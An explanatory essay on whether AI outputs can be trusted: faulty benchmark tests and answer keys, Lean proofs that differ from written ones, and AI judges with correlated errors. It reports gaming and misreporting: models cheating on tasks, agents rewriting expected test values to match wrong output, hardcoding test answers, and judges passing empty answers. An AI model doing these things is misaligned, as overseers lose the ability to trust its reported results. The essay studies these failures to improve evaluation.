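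The agents did all of the engineering. They repaired their computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments, and each wrote a script that reproduced every result in its paper. Both papers would probably have passed a test of whether the code ran and reproduced the same numbers. But the authors rejected both, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

Their main objection was that the conclusions didn't follow from the results. In the second project, the agent tried a handful of signals from inside the prediction model, found that they didn't help, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". Even if all the agent's calculations were correct, they wouldn't support that conclusion.

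Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI system had written them. The graders may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software around the model, and the new run failed in nearly all the same ways.

Anonymous peer review would keep graders from knowing who wrote the paper, but it is a noisy test. NeurIPS gave the same papers to two separate committees in 2014 and again in 2021. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. AI-written papers are also cheap to produce, so a developer can submit many and report only the successes. One may get in by luck, just as a wrong program can pass its tests after many rewrites.

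### Tests that reject correct answers

Tests can also reject correct outputs. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 from an older benchmark whose tests were known to be unreliable. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept the 500 that seemed sound. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports a later audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

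In 49 of the 138 problems, the tests required a detail that the problem description doesn't mention. One problem involves a program that draws diagrams of code. The model has to make it take account of type hints, which are notes about what kind of data a function expects. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, the name used by the programmer who fixed the bug, so a model that solves the problem with a differently named function fails immediately.

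In another 26, the tests checked for things nobody had asked for. In one case, a programmer had fixed three bugs in a single patch. The benchmark describes only one of those bugs but tests for all three, so a model that fixes only that one fails. The remaining seven had other faults.

These results seem to conflict with METR's. The maintainers in METR's study also reviewed 31 patches that the benchmark's tests had rejected, covering 27 problems, and found a valid patch for only one problem. But a flawed test doesn't always reject a correct patch, since a model may happen to use the function name the test expects, and many of the patches it does reject are wrong for other reasons. With only 27 problems, the true share of problems with a valid rejected patch could also be nearly one in five.

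OpenAI advised developers to switch to a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited that too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. Five engineers then reviewed each of the 286 and judged 249 broken. In a separate review, AI agents investigated the tasks and a researcher made the final decision, which put the number of broken tasks at 200. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its advice to use the benchmark.

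Some of the broken tasks have tests that check too little, so an incomplete solution passes. The engineers found this fault in 9.4% of all tasks and the agents in 4.1%. Models also seem to pass some of the broken tasks. The best models now score 80.3%, up from 23.3% eight months earlier. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 (72.6%) are sound, so a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least 56 broken ones.

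OpenAI has an interest in these findings, because tests that reject correct solutions lower its models' scores. But the examples it published are easy to check, and the thin tests it also complains about can raise those scores by accepting incorrect solutions.

### What an audit of selected problems can show

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems that OpenAI audited, not to all 500 in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI chose problems that a good model kept failing, and a test that rejects correct solutions is one of the main reasons a good model fails. Such tests are therefore likely to be much more common among the audited problems than among the other 362. If the engineers were right, at least 82 of the 500 problems (16.4%) are flawed, but the audit doesn't show how many more there are.

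The selection also hides tests that check too little. Models pass these tests, so the problems end up among the 362 that the auditors never examined. The audit is therefore reasonable evidence about false rejections but provides very little evidence about false passes. METR mainly examined patches that had passed, and so found mostly false passes. Anyone who read only one of the two studies would think the benchmark erred in only one direction.

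For SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI gives its percentages as shares of all 731 tasks. But nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter let through, so 27% to 34% is a minimum for the true share of faulty tasks, provided that the reviewers were right about the others. If engineers checked a random sample of 50 of the 445 and found nothing wrong, the rule of three would put the faulty share of the 445 at no more than about 6%, or roughly 27 tasks.

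The studies of passing patches have similar limits. Chong and colleagues used only changes to a single function in a single file. METR covered a quarter of the benchmark's projects, though it confirmed that the models' pass rates there were close to those on the whole benchmark.

### Wrong answers in an answer key

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has reviewed all of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems that experts wrote and vetted. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. A model submits a short program that returns its answer, and it gets one point if the answer is correct and none otherwise.

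At one stage Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of its FrontierMath problems and allowed for 10% to be cautious. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version, released on 12 June, addressed errors in 42% of them, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, leaving 338.

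The review covered every problem, so 42% is the error rate for the whole benchmark, apart from any errors the reviewers missed. That is more than four times the rate Epoch had considered a cautious assumption. Epoch had been collecting errors as people came across them, which happens rarely when problems take days to solve.

A wrong answer key makes a correct answer count as wrong. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a marketing agency's summary, says that the corrections raised all models' scores but left their ranking mostly unchanged. This is to be expected, since a wrong key lowers every good model's score by the same amount. The old version was therefore still usable for comparing models, but it was a poor guide to how often they were right.

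FrontierMath grades only the final answer, so a model that reaches the right number by faulty reasoning still gets the point, and better answer keys don't fix this. OpenAI also funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it.

### Outputs aimed at the test

Tests with accidental flaws become even less informative when a person or a training process tries to raise the score. An output can score higher because it does the task better or because it fits the test better, and the score doesn't show which. Training that rewards the score will therefore reinforce whichever is easier. At first that is often real improvement at the task, but once the remaining problems are hard, exploiting a gap in the test may be easier.

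A program written by someone who has never seen the pharmacist's twenty test weights might contain a fault that those weights miss, but it is unlikely to get all twenty doses right if its whole method is wrong. An AI system that can see the weights could write a program that stores the twenty correct doses and returns 0 for every other weight. This program would pass without being able to calculate a dose. A false-pass rate measured on ordinary faulty programs therefore underestimates the rate for programs written to pass the test. Researchers call it reward hacking when an AI system raises its score in a way its developers didn't intend.

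Developers can hide the tests, as SWE-bench does, but information about them leaks. In METR's 2025 study, the agents couldn't see the tests, yet several found the human programmer's solution on the web, and METR had to exclude those attempts. A model can also have seen the solution during training. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that it considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In one, the tests require a setting called `edit_only` that the description doesn't specify. In its written reasoning, the model recalled the setting from the notes to a later version of the software. Every leading model OpenAI examined could reproduce parts of some problems or solutions from memory. A patch produced this way may be correct, but it is weak evidence of how well the model will do on a bug that nobody has fixed yet.

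Cheating can make a score ambiguous. In June 2026 METR put the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the attempts in which the model had cheated. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts and cheats in 30 of them. Of the other 70, it succeeds in 40 and fails in 30. Its success rate is 40% if the attempts with cheating count as failures, 57% if they are left out (40 of 70), and 70% if they count as successes.

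None of these figures is clearly the right measure of what the model can do. The model might have solved some of the tasks honestly if it hadn't cheated, so 40% may be too low. Excluding the attempts in which it cheated assumes that it cheats equally often on easy and hard tasks, though cheating helps more on hard ones. But for someone deciding whether to trust a particular output, an attempt in which the model cheated is a failure, even if the model could have solved the task honestly.

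Telling a model not to cheat doesn't always work. According to The Next Web's *The mathematicians published machine-checkable proofs*, Google DeepMind set 100 agents to work on 71 conjectures written in Lean, and 14% cheated after being told not to. The article doesn't say how they cheated or how many the checks caught, so the figure is better evidence about the agents' behaviour than about Lean. Kirgis and colleagues read their agents' logs and code and found no significant reward hacking. Their agents gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them. The two settings differ too much to compare the rates, but a machine-scored formal target gives an agent something definite to aim at, unlike a request for a good paper.

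### Which failures better tests can cure

A missing test is the easiest problem to fix. If every bug fix had to come with a test that fails on the old program, the 15 patches in which GPT-4o changed nothing would all have failed. Planting bugs in correct solutions would reveal other tests that check too little. Someone other than the system under test should do this work, because an agent's own tests can all pass while its program lacks whole features, as happened in *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026).

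To find tests that are too strict, several programmers could each solve the problem from the description alone, without seeing one another's code. If the tests reject any solution that the programmers agree is correct, the tests require something the description doesn't. To check an answer key, a second expert can solve the problem without seeing the first expert's answer. But a single problem can take days, which is probably why so many errors in FrontierMath lasted until AI systems could help look for them.

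New and private problems avoid the issue of leaked solutions, but only until their own solutions leak. Developers can also cut off web access to prevent cheating and read the agent's logs to catch it. Fixing a gap that one agent exploited is worthwhile, but other gaps may remain, and a more capable agent will search for them more thoroughly.

Even the best tests miss other failures, because people can't state the standard in advance. A test can confirm that a patch includes documentation, but not that a stranger would find it helpful. The maintainers turned down almost a third of the human patches that their projects had once accepted, so no test could match every maintainer's judgment. A research paper is even harder to test, because whether its conclusion follows depends on experiments that the agent chose while doing the work. An expert has to read it, and that takes so long that Kirgis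 and colleagues could study only two papers.

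## Whether the thing checked is the thing claimed

A poor test accepts wrong outputs because it checks too little. A check can also work perfectly and still mislead people, because it checks something other than what they think it does. The dose program could run into this problem in three ways:

- The formal statement may not be the intended one. Doctors want a guarantee that no patient gets more than 100 mg a day, and a programmer proves that no single dose exceeds 100 mg.
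- The formal argument may not be the written one. A company publishes a readable proof that the program is safe and a Lean proof of the same theorem, and readers assume that Lean checked the proof they are reading.
- The model may not match the world. The program converts every weight into the right dose, but the scales on the ward read 200 g too high.

### Erdős problems that AI systems misread

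The mathematician Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand problems, many in a sentence or two. They have become popular targets for AI systems, and some of the resulting proofs solve a different problem from the one he meant.

Problem 124 is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of powers of certain bases, such as 3, 4 and 7, if each power of each base may appear only once. In November 2025 Boris Alexeev gave a Lean version of the problem to Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic. Aristotle found a proof within hours, and Lean accepted it. But this version counted 1 as a power of every base, because 3^0 = 1, and the extra 1s make the problem much easier. For example, 5 is 4 + 1, but no sum of the higher powers (3, 4, 7, 9, 16 and so on) equals 5. Erdős and three colleagues had posed a harder version without the 1s in 1996, and Aristotle's proof left it open. The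 easier version matched wording that Erdős had used elsewhere, where he had apparently left out a condition.

Google DeepMind met the same difficulty on a larger scale when it tested its AI agent Aletheia on Erdős problems listed as open. Human experts graded 200 of the agent's solutions and judged 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct. But the team reported that only 13 of the 63 answered the question Erdős had intended. The other 50 were valid proofs of something else, often something trivial. If the team had translated all 200 solutions into Lean using the agent's reading of each problem, a perfect proof checker would have rejected the 137 flawed ones but accepted all 63 others, including the 50 that did not answer the intended question.

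Lean users discussed the project in the forum thread *DeepMind's Aletheia Erdos problem* (Asher, 2026). Kevin Barreto, who had formalised one of Aletheia's proofs, said he had pushed for AI systems to formalise the solutions, but others turned the idea down because of the effort needed to confirm that the statements were right. Ralf Stephan put much of the blame on Erdős, whose problems often depend on assumptions he never wrote down and which, in many cases, nobody can recover from the text. Stephan said this had led to wrong statements in Formal Conjectures, Google DeepMind's collection of open problems written in Lean.

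### A wrong proof that became a correct one

Even when the formal statement is right, Lean may have checked a different argument from the one people read. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, demonstrate this with a school-level theorem:

If p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1, then p(x) ≥ 0 for every x ≥ −1.

The theorem is true, but the proof is wrong. It factorises p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and relies on both factors being at least 0 when x ≥ −1. Trying x = 0 reveals two mistakes. The factorisation gives −1, although p(0) is 1, and the factor x − 1 is negative. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). A square is never negative, and x + 1 is at least 0 when x ≥ −1, so p(x) is also at least 0, which proves the theorem.

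OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was given a bad written proof and asked to write the argument as a Lean proof that compiles. It returned a correct Lean proof that used the correct factorisation rather than the one in the written proof. Someone who saw only the written proof and the message that Lean had accepted the "translation" would conclude that the written proof was right.

Bastounis and colleagues trace this to how AI systems usually produce such translations. The system revises its Lean code until Lean accepts it as a proof of the theorem, but no step compares the code with the original argument. If the original argument is wrong, the system can succeed only by departing from it. It may also depart from a correct argument. When the researchers gave GPT-6 Astra a valid proof about matrices, it skipped a step and proved the theorem another way.

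### Lemma 8.6 of the Navier–Stokes paper

In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result and said it was sharing both a written proof and a Lean formalisation. Bastounis and colleagues compared parts of the two and found that they differ.

The first example is Lemma 8.6, an intermediate result about a function F that repeats in two directions, like a wallpaper pattern. The lemma limits the size of a second function, whose rate of change in a fixed direction is F, and the size of that second function's derivatives. (The first derivative measures how fast a function changes, the second how fast the first derivative changes, and so on.) In OpenAI's paper, a limit on the first m + 4 derivatives of F is enough to limit the first m derivatives of the second function. The closest theorem in the Lean code requires a limit on the first m + 5, so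 if m is 2, the paper uses six derivatives of F and the Lean code uses seven.

The difference arises because the two proofs sum a series differently. Both break F into waves of different frequencies and get the second function by dividing each wave by a number that may be very small. This division can enlarge a wave by a factor of roughly its frequency, and each extra derivative of F with a known bound offsets one such factor. With four extra derivatives, the waves shrink at least as fast as 1/frequency³, and with five, at least as fast as 1/frequency⁴. In two dimensions, the sum is finite whenever the power is greater than 2, so four extra derivatives should be enough. The Lean proof requires five, so its result is weaker.

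This probably makes no difference to the final theorem. F has derivatives of every order, so a fifth extra derivative is always available. The later steps in the Lean code also work with the weaker result, or Lean would have rejected the proof. But a mathematician who uses the paper's four-derivative limit elsewhere is relying on something Lean has not checked.

The other example is a bound on a pressure term, which the paper uses to show that two solutions must be the same. In the Lean code, the bound depends on an additional quantity and has a different proof. Simple substitution in the Lean version doesn't give the paper's version.

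### What the mismatch means for the result

Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they explicitly take no position on whether OpenAI's written proof is correct. They argue that Lean's acceptance of the code doesn't establish that the written proof is valid, so OpenAI's paper needs the same peer review as any other.

That seems right, though the Lean proof establishes that the paper's main conclusion is true. This isn't enough, because a bad argument can also have a true conclusion, as the cubic example shows.

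Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein* reports that the team noticed the discrepancy only after two weeks of detailed checking, and that OpenAI has confirmed it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, but a different one from the paper's.

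OpenAI's reply is a reasonable defence of the theorem, because a second proof doesn't weaken it. But OpenAI also concedes that Lean may have checked only one proof, and the other is the one in the paper, which mathematicians find so hard to read. The description of OpenAI's Lean files may have encouraged readers to rely on the check, because it calls the files formalisations of "the results presented in" the paper. That wording doesn't mean that the proofs match, but Lemma 8.6 is one of those results. Kevin Buzzard told mathematicians at the Royal Society in October that AI companies were doing only one part of the job.

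### How hard faithful translation is

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a theorem about the limits of translation. In a slightly simplified version of their example, a textbook defines N as the smallest whole number n for which a given equation has no solution in whole numbers from 0 upwards. It then states that (N + 1)² = N² + 2N + 1, which is elementary algebra if N exists.

Suppose the equation is x + y = n. It has a solution for every n, namely x = n and y = 0, so the N in the textbook's statement doesn't exist. Lean may still accept a translation of the statement, because its standard function for the smallest member of a set of whole numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. The code then treats N as 0, and the algebra works. Lean is right to accept the statement it received, which is true. The translator made the error by using that function without first establishing that N exists.

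Anyone can see the problem with x + y = n. But Bastounis and colleagues prove that no program can decide, for every equation of this kind with nine or more unknowns besides n, whether N exists. Confirming that N exists requires finding an n and ruling out infinitely many possible solutions, while confirming that it doesn't requires showing that all of the infinitely many values of n have a solution.

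Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Even a machine that could solve this halting problem would be unable to decide in every case whether N exists. By making the definition of N more complicated, Bastounis and colleagues construct an endless series of problems, each harder than the last. They conclude that no AI system can respond to every text with either a faithful translation or a correct statement that none is possible.

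The theorem has modest consequences for practice. It rules out a translator that always answers and is always right, but not one that sometimes outputs "I don't know", which Bastounis and colleagues say a trustworthy system would have to do. It also doesn't measure how often real textbooks contain definitions like that of N. A translator could often avoid the problem with such definitions by writing "N exists" as an explicit assumption, leaving someone else to prove it. The theorem also doesn't explain the mismatch in Lemma 8.6, where people could compare four derivatives with five once they had worked out what the code meant.

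In spring 2026 Meta announced that its AI system had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, producing about 500,000 lines of code that compiled. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who examined the results. Jack McCarthy looked at a book for which Meta claimed to have formalised 56% of the target statements, and couldn't find one formalised statement without a fatal error. Brian Nugent looked at the algebraic geometry book, and said that the results the system had proved, about 60% of the book, were exactly those Mathlib already contained. Meta had checked the translations for faithfulness, but mainly with other AI systems. These comments cover only two of the 26 books, so they don't give an error rate for the collection, but they show that half a million lines of code can compile and still contain many wrong statements.

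### Programs and machines

Software has a further gap because programs run on physical machines. In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* that a proof about a program can't guarantee what a computer will do. The proof describes an abstract machine, which adds 2 and 2 correctly by definition, but people can only find out by observation whether a particular chip does. Fetzer concluded that mathematicians can verify an algorithm conclusively, but that verifying a running program always depends on assumptions about the machine.

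The article angered many computer scientists, who replied that nobody in the field had claimed to prove facts about hardware. Fetzer's distinction is still correct, and a fault in the division circuits of Intel's Pentium processor illustrated it six years later. The correct value of 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 is about 1.33382, but the chip gave 1.33374. Even a program with a flawless proof would have produced a wrong result if it relied on that division.

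Such proofs are still useful, because a proof removes one source of error even if others remain. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues at the University of Washington looked for the remaining errors in three distributed systems whose developers had published machine-checked proofs of correctness. A distributed system is a program that runs on several computers connected by a network. By testing the systems and reading their code, the researchers found 16 bugs. Some crashed servers, and others returned wrong results to users.

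They found no bugs in the verified protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate. Most of the bugs were where the verified code met unverified code, such as the code that packs a request into a message for the network. In one system, a user could hide an extra command inside an ordinary request. Other bugs were in the specifications and the verification tools. One tool could report success after the program that searches for proofs had crashed.

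The proofs worked as intended, and the errors were in things the developers had assumed. Where the bugs were is informative, even though the sample is only three systems, all of them research projects rather than mature products.

A proof about equations can also be correct without predicting how the physical system they model will behave. OpenAI's theorem is that the Navier–Stokes equations allow a smooth flow to reach an infinite speed. Real water can't do this. The equations treat a fluid as continuous, but water consists of molecules, so the equations no longer describe it at small enough scales.

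### Remedies and the judgement they need

One remedy is to settle the formal statement before anyone looks for a proof, as mathematicians had done for the Riemann Hypothesis. But this also locks in any mistakes in the statement. The Lean version of Problem 124 existed before Aristotle tried to solve it, and it was still the easier problem. Someone who knows the subject has to decide whether a statement captures what people wanted to know.

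Experts who understand both Lean and the relevant mathematics can read the statement and every definition it depends on, but such people are scarce. The reading also takes time that companies may not want to allow. OpenAI set up an independent group of mathematicians in September to help review and present its results, but NPR reports that the group has no say in how fast the company pursues new ones.

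Reviewers can also test a definition on cases where they know the answer. Suppose an AI system defines a prime as a number above 1 that no number from 2 to 10 divides, except possibly itself. This is correct for every number up to 120, so a reviewer who tried the first hundred numbers would find nothing wrong. But it wrongly counts 121, which is 11 × 11, as prime. A better test is to try to prove well-known theorems from the definition. For example, every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in only one way, apart from their order. That theorem fails under this definition because 121 would be both a prime and 11 × 11. Reviewers should also confirm that something satisfies a theorem's assumptions. A theorem about patients who weigh both less than 3 kg and more than 5 kg is true whatever its conclusion, because there are no such patients. Lean can check the answers to such tests, but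 a person has to choose the tests and know what the answers should be.

To help readers check a paper against its code, some Lean projects publish a "blueprint", a readable version of the proof that links each statement to its Lean counterpart so the two can be compared. AI systems can help with the comparison. GPT-6 Astra described the mismatch in Lemma 8.6 in under four minutes, although Bastounis and colleagues had told it which lemma to look at. A person also has to decide which differences matter, because a missing assumption may look as minor as a harmless change of notation. A company that hasn't made the comparison can at least say that Lean checked the theorem and not the paper.

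For software, developers can list what a proof assumes and test those assumptions. Fonseca and colleagues built testing tools for the boundary between verified and unverified code, and the tools could automatically detect 13 of the 16 bugs they had found. Developers still have to think of the assumptions first. In the hospital, somebody would have to remember that the dose program assumes a correct weight, and check the scales with a known weight.

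## Whether one AI system can verify another's output

Bastounis and colleagues needed two weeks to find a mismatch in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proofs. GPT-6 Astra described it in minutes, though they had told it where to look. People can't read everything themselves, so they will probably have to leave much more checking to AI systems. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) reports that submissions to ICLR, a leading AI conference, grew from 1,013 in 2018 to 19,619 in 2026. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) reports that another conference, AAAI, had AI systems review all 22,977 papers submitted to its main track for 2026.

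### When checking is easier than producing

The other argument for AI checkers is that checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Finding the two prime factors of 8,633 takes some trial and error, but anyone given 89 and 97 can multiply them in a minute. Formal proofs are similar. Alpöge and Claude worked on the Riemann Hypothesis for weeks, and one kernel checked the result in a little over three minutes.

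A checker can easily confirm that each paper cited in a literature review exists and, with more work, that it supports the sentence that cites it. But to confirm that the review leaves out nothing important, the checker has to search the literature again, which is much of the work of writing a review. A ten-year plan is even harder to check, because nobody can see whether it works until the ten years have passed.

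AI checkers seem to have trouble noticing omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI systems review them. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures. A checker can notice a deletion only if it knows what should have been there, whereas a wrong number is on the page.

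### Judges and trained verifiers

The simplest AI checker is a language model used as a judge. A user gives it the question and the output, perhaps with a list of criteria, and asks for a verdict. The verdict can depend on how the user words the request. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) tested six models on proofs that people had already graded, and the wording affected every model's accuracy. The smaller models were at most about 10% less accurate than the best ones, but up to about 25% less consistent when they judged the same proof repeatedly.

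A trained verifier is a model that developers have trained to tell right outputs from wrong ones, usually as follows:

1. A model writes many solutions to problems with known answers.
2. The developers label each solution right or wrong.
3. They train a second model to predict the label from the solution.
4. The second model scores new solutions, and the developers keep the one with the highest score.

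Error rates vary widely among AI systems that check answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of published measurements, cites a language model that passed 33.6% of wrong answers to mathematics problems and rejected 16.2% of right ones. It also cites a trained verifier that passed only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones, although researchers had made those wrong answers artificially. If 60% of all answers were right and these rates held, 79% of the answers the language model passed would be right, compared with 98% of those the trained verifier passed.

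Some judges also accept answers with no content. When researchers submitted a single symbol or a stock opening phrase as the answer, Llama-3-70B accepted it 80.6% of the time on average and GPT-4o 14.6%. A developer who uses such a judge to reward a model may therefore teach the model to produce empty answers.

### Grading the steps or only the answer

A student who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two 6s gets 1/4, which is correct. Outcome grading checks only the final answer, so the student gets full marks. Step grading checks each step of the reasoning and rejects the crossing out.

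In 2022 Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind used school word problems to compare grading final answers with grading each reasoning step. Both methods led to similar numbers of right answers, and grading final answers needed far less labelling. But getting correct reasoning required feedback on the steps or a trained model that imitated such feedback. At best, the researchers cut the share of right answers with faulty reasoning from 14.0% to 3.4%.

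The next year Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI worked on more difficult, competition-style problems. They collected about 800,000 human labels on individual solution steps and trained a verifier to estimate the probability that each step was correct. A solution's score was the product of these probabilities, so a solution with steps at 0.95, 0.9 and 0.2 scored 0.17. They had the verifier choose among 1,860 solutions to each problem. Its choice had the right answer 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for a verifier trained only on final answers and 69.6% for taking the most common answer.

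Step grading matters most for proofs, because the conclusion is known in advance and only the reasoning needs checking. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) points out that one false claim can make a proof unsound even if every later step follows correctly from it.

AI judges still miss errors in proofs. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025), GPT-5 judged 48 attempted proofs of two hard Olympiad problems. All 48 had critical errors, but GPT-5 passed seven of them. The best models are more than 90% accurate on a standard set of proofs, but even at that accuracy, most proofs that pass will be wrong if nearly all the proofs being judged are wrong. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) compared 20 models with expert graders and also found considerable room for improvement.

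Stricter procedures can help. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes an agent that found the fatal flaw in all ten invalid proofs it received, while the simpler methods tested missed the flaws. Ten proofs is a small sample, so the agent could still pass as many as 26% of invalid proofs. It also verified eight of 11 valid proofs and stopped at the other three because they relied on unstated conventions. One divided by numbers that the stated definition allowed to be zero. Specialists normally assume they aren't zero, so the rejection was false, but some authors would still welcome rejections of this kind.

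Step graders can also respond to wording instead of logic. *Checking the Checkers* cites an experiment in which researchers trained a model to score well with a step grader, and 43% of the improvement in its score disappeared when they rephrased the model's answers.

### Agents that tested their own code

Coding agents often write tests for their own programs. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) cites research finding that many of these tests mainly display what the program does and include few conditions that could fail. Such tests do little to show whether the program is correct.

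Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, studied how agents' own checks fail. They set 17 programming tasks based on the finite element method, which engineers use to calculate how a structure bends or vibrates by dividing it into small pieces. Six models attempted each task five times in each of two software setups, for a total of 1,020 attempts. The agents could run, test and revise their programs before submitting them. Hamdi and colleagues then compared each submitted program's results with those of a correct program on inputs they had chosen in advance.

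The agents submitted 926 programs, of which 249 (27%) were wrong. In every one of these 249 cases, the agent had done some checking of its own. Hamdi and colleagues sorted the failures of that checking into six categories, and one case could belong to several:

| What went wrong | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The tests covered too few situations | 182 (73.1%) | GPT-5.6 Sol tested its program only on a perfect cube, and it failed on a distorted shape |
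| The agent relied on general properties | 175 (70.3%) | GLM-5.2 confirmed a symmetry that every correct program has, but its program was still wrong |
| The test and the program shared an error | 71 (28.5%) | Kimi K3 misunderstood a material property and used the same misunderstanding to calculate the expected results |
| The agent altered the test or its reading of the result to fit | 30 (12.0%) | Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected value with a calculation that matched its wrong output |
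| The agent changed the program after testing it | 15 (6.0%) | GPT-5.6 Luna altered a formula, and the program then gave an impossible negative value |
| The test was too lenient | 11 (4.4%) | GPT-5.6 Luna allowed an error larger than the movement it was measuring, so zero would have passed |

The 30 cases are the most worrying, because a check had revealed a discrepancy and the agent explained it away instead of correcting the program. This was about as common in one setup (17 of 146 wrong programs) as in the other (13 of 103), although only the first required the agent's latest run to have finished without an error before it accepted a program. That rule could encourage an agent to weaken a test, but it can't be the whole explanation.

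The 12.0% is a share of the wrong programs, and the 30 cases are only 2.9% of all attempts. Nobody looked for the same behaviour among the agents whose programs were correct. AI judges assigned the categories: three models read the record of each failed attempt and agreed completely on 104 of them, and a fourth model decided the other 145. The researchers had read more than 20 of the records to develop the categories, but most of the labels are AI outputs that no person has checked.

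### A separate tester

Hamdi and colleagues also tried having a different model do the testing. The tester worked from the task description and could run the program but not read its code, so it was less likely to copy the programmer's assumptions. Only the tester could approve a program for submission.

In one task, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a program to model a rubber-like material, and its results matched a known solution almost exactly. GPT-6 Astra, the tester, then shifted the whole edge of the object by the same distance. Everything inside should have moved with it, but an interior point ended up in the wrong place. Fable traced the error to an incorrect formula and fixed it, and the final program was correct.

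With Astra as programmer and Fable as tester, 79 of 85 programs were correct, up from 70 when Astra answered once without running any code. With the roles reversed, the number rose only from 74 to 75. Hamdi and colleagues didn't test either model alone with the ability to run code, so part of the larger gain may come from running the code rather than from adding a second model. Across both arrangements, the testers approved all 16 of the incorrect programs.

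The model that wrote the most correct programs was not the best at testing them. When the models answered once without running code, 87.1% of Fable's programs were correct, but only 49.9% of its tests both accepted a correct program and rejected the faulty ones. GPT-5.6 Luna wrote correct programs 54.1% of the time, and 74.3% of its tests met that standard. The two percentages measure different things, but the difference in rankings is evidence against assuming that any model that can do a task can also check it. The more successful pair had Fable as its tester, so a high test score didn't guarantee a better partnership either.

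### Two checkers with the same blind spot

Suppose two checkers each pass 10% of wrong outputs, and a user accepts an output only if both pass it. If their errors are independent, the second checker passes 10% of the wrong outputs that the first one missed, so 1% get past both. If they tend to miss the same errors, the same 10% may get past both, and the second checker then catches nothing the first one missed. Among 400 wrong programs, about 4 would pass both checkers in the first case and as many as 40 in the second.

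A hospital's table might list the total daily dose, and an AI system might misread it and write a program that gives that amount at each dose. A second system that misreads the table in the same way will approve the program. A third won't help if it learned to read such tables from the same sort of text.

Most cases lie between these extremes. If both checkers have false-pass rate f and the correlation between their errors is ρ (0 for unrelated errors, 1 for identical ones), the share of wrong outputs that get past both is

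f² + ρf(1 − f)

With f = 10% and ρ = 0.5, this gives 5.5%, halfway between the 10% for one checker and the 1% for two independent ones.

For a panel of n judges with average correlation ρ, statisticians use a related formula to estimate how many independent judges would provide as much information:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

As n grows, this approaches 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand judges are worth only about two.

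### How often models make the same errors

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. A model acting as a judge marks a wrong answer right if it would have given the same answer itself, so judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially ones from the same company.

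Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge 1,000 pairs of sentences, for example by deciding whether one sentence contradicted the other. All nine were wrong about 51 pairs. If the judges had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for independent judges of the same accuracy.

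*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found the same problem in newer models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the better of two answers 91–93% of the time, but they made errors together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. *SynthAVE* (2026) measured 21 combinations of model and instructions that labelled products for online shops.

| Panel | Average correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
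|---|---|---|
| Nine models (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Five small models with two sets of instructions each (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
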